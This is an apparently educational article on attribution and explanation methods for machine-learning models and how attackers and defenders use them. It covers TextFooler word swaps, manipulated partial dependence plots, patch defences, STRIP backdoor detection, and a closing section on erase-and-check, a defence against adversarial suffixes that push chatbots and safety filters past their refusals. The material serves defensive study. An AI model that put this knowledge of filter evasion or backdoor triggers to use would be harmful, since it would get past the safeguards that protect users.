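An analyst who plants a signal in the training data to test an explanation should first change that signal alone and confirm that the output responds, because the model may ignore it. Even a complete list of the features a model uses doesn't determine what their scores should be. For example, a model that computes (1 OR 1) uses both values, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore scores both as 0, and it would fail a test that counts how many used features an explanation finds, even though its scores accurately describe the effect of each removal.

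The larger weakness of these tests is that they usually use simple or artificial models. A method that fails on such models is hard to trust anywhere, but one that passes may still fail on a large network.

### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods often agree on little, so running several and trusting whatever they agree on may not help an analyst who has no known correct explanation to check against. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. They also asked data scientists how they resolved such conflicts, and many used ad hoc rules of thumb.

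A low correlation doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. In the dog photograph, the rank correlation between the Shapley values and LIME's scores is only 1/3, yet both are computed exactly from the same 16 outputs. Agreement can also mislead, since occlusion, RISE and LIME may all mark the lawn as important if they all grey it out.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Sarpong and Commey connect this disagreement to a theorem. As they describe it, no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so disagreement is unavoidable. The actual theorem is narrower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about methods that satisfy both of these conditions:

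- Complete: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between this prediction and the average prediction for inputs X drawn from a baseline distribution.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions, so the conditions are compatible. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME, RISE or optimised masks.

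The theorem is about using a feature's score to infer how the output would respond to a change in that feature near its present value. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Suppose that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and that the baseline distribution includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. Then no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Formally, for any such rule,

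specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin flip reaches this limit.

In an example with one feature, an applicant has an income of 3 and the baseline is 0. Model A's output is a third of the income. Model B's output equals the income up to 2, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so any complete method must give income a score of 1 in both. But a small raise would increase A's output and decrease B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model exists for every combination of score and local behaviour.

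A leave-one-out score that replaces income with 0 also fails on the example, so a method isn't reliable just because the theorem doesn't cover it. Shapley values still correctly divide the gap between the prediction and the average, but people often want to know something else. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow in general.

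A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. To get the true answers, they moved one feature in small steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on images. The image results matter less for occlusion maps, because each feature was a single pixel and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel slightly.

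Their alternative is to skip the scores and query the model near the input. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the feature can move by up to δ, and we want to detect an effect of at least ε. With n random queries, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that may move together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. Direct queries therefore work best for a narrow question about a few features.

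### Rankings that change with the network

A method that does well on one network may do badly on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,000 photographs to compare 13 methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven newer networks based wholly or partly on transformers.

One of their tests measures how often the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box around the object. A randomly chosen pixel would fall inside the box 61% of the time. The table shows the results for the three perturbation methods and for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last feature maps and their gradients.

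| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 11.0 s |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 s |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.5 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.03 s |

The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. A developer who picks an explanation method because it did well on ResNet-50 therefore has little reason to expect it to do well on a newer network. The networks differ in size as well as design, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

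Nishankar and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods take far longer without a matching gain in fidelity. For most purposes, I would not call what the table measures "fidelity".

The test only checks whether a map highlights the object, so a faithful map of the husky classifier would fail by highlighting the snow. The box also takes in area around the object, which makes the test easier to pass. Grad-CAM's perfect score on MaxViT-S drops to 0.60 when the measure is the share of the map's brightness inside the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues didn't compute that measure for the perturbation methods.

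They also tested faithfulness more directly by replacing 224 random pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlating the change in output with the total score of the replaced pixels. The average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

The methods may still differ in faithfulness. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image, so replacing them may hardly affect the output. With only 20 pairs of numbers, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed values varied between images by 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which makes it harder to predict from a map whether the output will rise or fall. They limit their conclusion to this setup and recommend against relying on any single measure.

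### Comparison with human gaze

Some researchers compare heatmaps with recordings of where people look. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 25 people looking at birds, 20 looking at faces and one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays. Their heatmaps came from methods that use the networks' internals, but the same comparison works for an occlusion map.

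The Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 correlated with human gaze at 0.74 for birds but only 0.15 for X-rays. The next table gives the X-ray results for other combinations of model and method. Jensen-Shannon similarity treats each map as a distribution of attention over the image and measures how much the two distributions overlap. The "frozen" transformer kept nearly all of its original weights during training on the task.

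| Model | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity to gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Score-CAM maps) | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

Freezing the transformer reduced its accuracy and made its maps more similar to gaze by one measure but less similar by the other. The least accurate model had the highest similarity. Stefani and colleagues think that its maps mark the right region with the wrong intensities. A simpler possibility is that the maps are spread thinly over the whole image. If a radiologist divides her attention between four regions in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a uniform map has a similarity of 0.96 to her gaze.

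Even a perfect measure of similarity would not test faithfulness, because the gaze recording is the same whichever model we are explaining. If people look at the animal's muzzle, a faithful map of the husky classifier would match their gaze poorly, while a false map that marked the muzzle would match it well. Agreement with gaze measures plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Stefani and colleagues likewise say they don't consider a method better for resembling human behaviour. If other tests have shown that a map is faithful, a mismatch with an expert's gaze can still be a useful warning about the model.

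### Do people find the faults?

A faithful explanation is of little use if people don't notice the problem it reveals. In the husky study, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's maps, and few trusted the model. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, 89% of people recruited online picked the better of two text classifiers when shown LIME explanations of carefully selected examples.

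The husky study was an easy case because snow is visible, fills a definite part of the picture, and obviously isn't part of a wolf. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether the maps would have made them distrust a good one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in images, trained networks that verifiably relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

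It is difficult for any heatmap to show that a model relies on background blur, just as LIME's patches can't express a sepia tone. The map can highlight the background, but the user will probably suspect the scenery rather than the blur. A user who already suspects the blur can test it without a heatmap, by sharpening the background and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

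## How do attackers and defenders use the same measurements?

A high leave-one-out score marks a feature that the prediction depends on, so a small change there may overturn the prediction. If deleting "superb" from a film review lowers a classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, a developer learns that the classifier relied on that word, and an attacker learns to replace it first. The replacement may still fail, because a synonym can provide the same evidence, but the attacker has far fewer words to try.

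Defenders can make the same measurements on a suspicious input. Hiding, blending or deleting something an attacker has added often affects the model's output differently from doing the same to the rest of the input.

### Choosing which words to change

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that needs only their output scores. It ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the scores, then replaces the highest-ranked words with others of similar meaning until the label changes. On a sample of film reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing only 6.1% of the words. It took about 1,100 queries per review.

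Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributed by repeating the attack on randomly chosen words. They changed the same share of words and searched for substitutes in the same way.

| Text | BERT's accuracy before | After changing random words | After changing the highest-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
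| Pairs of sentences | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

The comparison is also evidence that leave-one-out scores are faithful. Deleting words can introduce errors into the scores, and a deletion curve can repeat those errors because it also deletes words. This test replaced words instead, and the highest-ranked words still mattered.

The accuracy figures overstate the damage because they count some correct answers as errors. An attack succeeds only if the right answer stays the same. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the model judges whether "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the statement no longer follows, and a model that changes its answer is correct. People who labelled the original and altered texts gave matching labels for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples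 in Natural Language* (2020) found that TextFooler's altered texts frequently violated the attack's own rules about preserving meaning and grammar, and introduced a stricter version, TFAdjusted. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the usual success rate fundamentally flawed because it ignores the quality of the altered texts.

The weakness was real and has lasted. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on one dataset from 78.0% to 26.0%. Training on altered texts helps only a little. When Jin and colleagues added such texts to BERT's training data, its accuracy on attacked film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

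### Falsified explanations

An attacker can also change the explanation instead of the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list this among the well-documented failures of attribution methods, noting that small manipulations can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. A developer can build a model that behaves differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so that its explanations look harmless even though its decisions on real inputs are harmful.

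An attacker can manipulate a partial dependence plot more simply, by choosing the dataset over which the model's output is averaged. For the model f = x₁x₂, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line whose slope is the average of x₂. The output therefore appears to rise with x₁ if x₂ averages 0.5 in the dataset and to fall if x₂ averages −0.5, even though the model and the x₁ column are the same in both cases.

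In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) searched automatically for altered datasets that bent a partial dependence curve towards a chosen shape, without changing the variable on the horizontal axis. For a support vector machine that predicts heart attacks, one altered dataset made the curve for age rise and another made it fall. They also altered the plot for the patient's sex, which in their scenario the model should not use. One dataset put the plotted value at about 0.5, which hid the model's reliance on sex, and another put it at about 0.7, which made the model look unfair.

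The alterations were hard to see. Baniecki and colleagues measured them with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. But they altered only two columns for this plot and left at least ten unchanged. If the average includes the unchanged columns, the distance for the altered ones must be several times larger, and an auditor who checked each column separately would be more likely to notice the changes.

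The model limits how much the curve's shape can change. If the model has the form g(x) + h(others), altering the other columns only moves the whole curve up or down. Baniecki and colleagues searched for the dataset that changed the shape of the age curve most, and reported the average squared change. Its square root, a typical change in predicted probability, was about 0.03 for a decision tree, 0.02 for a neural network and 0.001 for a linear model. The largest of these is small but enough to reverse a shallow slope. For boosted trees, the squared change was about 300 times as large with 320 trees as with 10. Random forests, by contrast, became more stable as they grew.

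The attack assumes that the auditor has no access to the original data, so the best check is to collect an independent sample of real cases and redraw the plot. The auditor can also draw a separate curve for each case. If the curves are nearly parallel, the choice of rows has little effect on the shape of the average curve. If they cross or slope in different directions, the average depends heavily on which rows the developer supplied.

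Baniecki and colleagues also recommend running their search as a test before anyone relies on a plot. They advise several runs, because separate runs on the same model sometimes produced opposite curves. Sarpong and Commey advise reporting the reference values, the fill-in rule and the distribution of perturbations. An auditor needs these to recompute the score for a single prediction. Recomputing would still not expose a model that treats perturbed inputs differently from real ones. For that, the auditor needs real cases that are nearly alike, such as two applicants who differ mainly in sex.

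### Covering a patch whose position is unknown

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image classifier err when someone sticks it on an object. The attacker can choose every pixel inside the patch but none outside it. A mask over the patch would remove the threat, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed for any image classifier, solves this with a set of masks, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks move s pixels at a time, each mask must be at least

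m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Otherwise a patch could fall between two neighbouring masks and stick out of both.

If an image is 6 pixels wide and a patch is 2 pixels wide, then with s = 2 the masks must be 3 pixels wide. They cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. The last mask moves only one pixel so that it stays inside the image.

| Pixels under the patch | A mask that covers them |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–3 |
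| 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 4–5 | 3–5 or 4–6 |
| 5–6 | 4–6 |

On a 6 × 6 image, the defence combines the three horizontal positions with the three vertical ones to get nine masks of 3 × 3 pixels.

1. Apply each mask in turn and run the classifier. If all nine labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the masks whose label differs from the most common one. Keep one of these masks in place, add each of the nine as a second mask and run the classifier again.
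3. If the label never changes, output it. If it does, discard this mask and try the next dissenting one.
4. If no dissenting label survives, output the most common label.

Suppose the image shows a dog, and a patch in the top left corner makes the classifier label it "cat". Only the top left mask covers the patch, so the first round might give "dog" once, "cat" seven times and, by the attacker's design, "fox" once. The defence tests "fox" by keeping its mask and adding the others one at a time. When the second mask covers the top left corner, the patch is hidden and the label becomes "dog", so the defence discards "fox". It then tests the mask that gave "dog". That mask already hides the patch, so the second masks hide only parts of an ordinary picture of a dog. If the label stays "dog" for all nine, the defence outputs "dog", even though seven of the first-round labels were "cat".

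#### When a prediction is certain to survive

Xiang and colleagues prove that no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's output if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The proof depends on the attacker changing nothing outside the patch. A mask that covers the patch therefore makes the attacked image identical to the clean image with the same mask.

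- All the labels in the first round can't agree on a wrong answer, because one mask covers the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label.
- If the most common label is wrong, the right label is among the dissenters, and it survives because the classifier is correct under every pair of masks.

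For the small grid, the defender has to check 45 masked images, nine with one mask and 36 with two different masks. The condition holds only if no two masks together hide enough evidence to change the prediction. A photograph with redundant evidence can pass, but one of a small bird that fits under a single mask will probably fail.

Checking the condition requires the true label, so a defender can use it to evaluate the defence on test images but not to certify a new photograph. The share of test images that pass, called the certified accuracy, is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence.

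Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with 36 masks and a vision transformer that was 84.8% accurate without it.

| Size of the square patch | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The best earlier defence certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and it classified only 54.6% of clean images correctly. For about 22% of images, PatchCleanser classified the clean image correctly but couldn't certify the answer, so an attack on them may or may not succeed.

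A 2% patch on a 224-pixel photograph is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the stride s is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide, four times the patch's area. Using more masks would allow each one to be smaller and hide less of the object, but every extra mask requires another query. An image takes 36 queries if the model's prediction is the same under every mask, and 36², or 1,296, in the worst case. The setting with the highest certified accuracy took 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

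The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. Overestimating the patch size is safer, but it requires larger masks, which lower certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was 20.5% against a patch 112 pixels wide, which fills a quarter of the image. Extending the guarantee from square patches to all rectangular ones covering up to 1% of the image requires masks of several shapes, which lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 images.

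Several later defences build on the same procedure. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) studies how to train classifiers to be more accurate on masked images. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks to feature maps inside the network, so it is not a black-box method. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to classifiers that give an image several labels, such as every object in a street scene. It still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

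### The spread of leave-one-out scores

Many adversarial examples change every pixel slightly instead of a few pixels completely, so no mask can cover the change. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) try to detect these images rather than repair them. They noticed that an attack invisible to the eye drastically changes an image's leave-one-out scores and makes them more spread out.

The basic detector sets each pixel to zero in turn and computes that pixel's score. It then measures the spread of the scores with the interquartile range, the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Here are two made-up lists for five pixels.

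| Image | Scores, sorted | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial | −0.15, −0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.12 |

The detector raises an alarm when the range exceeds a threshold. The range is better than the gap between the highest and lowest scores because a few extreme pixels don't affect it.

The method assumes that an attack pushes the image into an unstable region just across the border between two classes, where small changes move the probabilities a lot. But an attacker can push the image further, until the model is very confident in the wrong class. Changes to the image then barely move the probabilities, and the scores bunch together again. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the basic detector fails on such images.

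Their full method, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), therefore also measures the spread inside the network, where some uncertainty remains. It needs no extra runs of the model, but it does need access to the network's internal activity and a set of known adversarial examples to learn from. Using CIFAR-10 images, Yang and colleagues trained it on a widely used attack at mixed confidence levels and set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary images caused a false alarm.

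| Confidence of the attack | Adversarial images detected |
|---|---|
| Low | 21% |
| Mixed | 42% |
| High | 94% |

The best of the three other detectors tested found 17% of the mixed attacks. The poor result on low-confidence attacks is surprising, since these images should be closest to the border. Perhaps the detector had learned too little about them, because all its training examples came from attacks with a higher confidence setting.

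False alarms would be a problem in practice. If one image in a thousand is adversarial and the detector finds 42% of them, a 5% false-alarm rate produces more than a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches. The detector also requires a lot of computation because it needs one masked copy of the image per pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture needs 1,024 copies, and a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would need about 50,000.

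ML-LOO did well on some attacks it hadn't trained on. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 97% of the images from an attack that uses only the model's decisions, but just 14% of those from a simple one-step gradient attack. The main experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep the scores close together, and the detector offers no guarantee against such an attacker.

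### Predictions that refuse to change

A company that pays someone else to train its model may get back a model with a backdoor, also called a trojan. The model works normally until the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because their images don't contain the trigger.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects inputs that carry a trigger by perturbing them so heavily that the prediction should change. It blends the incoming image with other images, one at a time. Blending a handwritten 8 with a 3 or a 5 normally changes a digit classifier's prediction, but if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the classifier predicts "7" every time. A stable prediction is suspicious after such heavy blending, whereas it is a good sign in PatchCleanser, whose masks leave most of the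 object visible.

To measure stability, STRIP computes the entropy of the model's output for each of N blends and averages it:

H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ)

Here pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. With ten classes, H ranges from 0 bits, when the model assigns a probability of 1 to a single class for every blend, to 3.32 bits, when it assigns all classes equal probability for every blend. An image with a very low H probably contains a trigger.

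The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If H follows a bell curve, a threshold of 0.28 wrongly flags about 1% of clean images. Every image with the trigger had an H below 0.00000001.

With 100 blends per image and a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggers on CIFAR-10 or a set of traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits with a square trigger. Digits may have been harder because H measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the label changes between blends. If the model confidently labeled one blend of a clean 8 as "3" and the next as "5", H would be 0 and STRIP would raise a false alarm. Clean digits did have a low average H of about 0.2, which leaves less room for a threshold. Counting how often the label changes would avoid this problem.

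For the traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate all the images, and the check then added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the model already needed. STRIP also works with large triggers, which defeat SentiNet, an earlier detector that uses an attribution map directly as a defence. As Gao and colleagues describe it, SentiNet finds the region that most influences a prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto other images to see whether they get the same wrong label. A large cut-out covers so much of the other images that this test is no longer informative.

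STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input. An attacker can make a trigger that works only on some classes, such as pictures of animals. Blending then disturbs the evidence that the trigger depends on, and Gao and colleagues say that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers. They also tested a model trained to give varied answers to blended images containing the trigger. This training hid the triggers, but it also raised H for clean images to above 3 bits, close to the maximum, so a defender who knew what H to expect would have become suspicious. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images, with a suitable perturbation for each kind of input.

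### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can make a chatbot comply by adding a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the end of a request. The same string can get the request past a safety filter, a separate model that labels prompts as safe or harmful. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

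If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches every attacked request whose original the filter would have flagged, whatever the added tokens are. Certifying the defence only requires measuring the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that have not been attacked. A filter made by instructing the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, detected all 120 that they had set aside for testing. It would probably do worse on other kinds of requests, because its training and test requests came from the same collection.

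The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt of 40 tokens, including the attacker's.

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens erased | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 10,701 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | About 619 billion |

Each extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a frozen program?" can leave "How do I kill a". With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the defence had to erase blocks anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed more accurate, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Even DistilBERT needed 28 seconds per prompt to check every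 way of erasing up to six scattered tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random sample of the shortened prompts, and with a 30% sample it caught more than 90% of the attacks in their test. Another, GreedyEC, deletes each token in turn, permanently removes the one whose absence most raises the "harmful" score, and repeats. TextFooler uses the same ranking by deletion to find words that support a correct label, whereas GreedyEC uses it to find tokens that support a false one. After nine rounds, GreedyEC caught over 94% of the attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of safe prompts. For a 40-token prompt, nine rounds take 324 checks, which is more than the full procedure needs when the attack's tokens are at the end but far fewer than it needs when they are scattered.

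The guarantee covers only added tokens. It doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request or surrounds it with a story longer than d tokens. It also doesn't help when the filter misses a harmful request in its original form.

### Defences against swapped words

Erasing tokens doesn't undo a word-swapping attack like TextFooler, because deleting a swapped word doesn't bring the original back. A certificate against swaps has to cover every text the attacker could produce from a list of allowed substitutes. A review with 20 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to check one by one.

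*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) proposes a method called the Growth Bound Matrix and compares it with eleven other defences on BERT, using TextFooler as the attack. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify robustness to word substitutions. Any such certificate holds only for the substitutes on its list, just as PatchCleanser's depends on the assumed size of the patch, and an attacker may use a word that isn't on the list.

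*RTD-Guard* (2026) detects attacked texts instead of certifying predictions, and treats the classifier as a black box. It uses replaced-token detection, a technique developed for training language models, in which a model learns to spot replaced words in a text. This suits attacks that leave slightly odd words in the text. TextFooler, for example, changed "The boys are in band uniforms" to "The boys are in band garment". Attacks with stricter rules about meaning and grammar, such as TFAdjusted, should leave fewer odd words.
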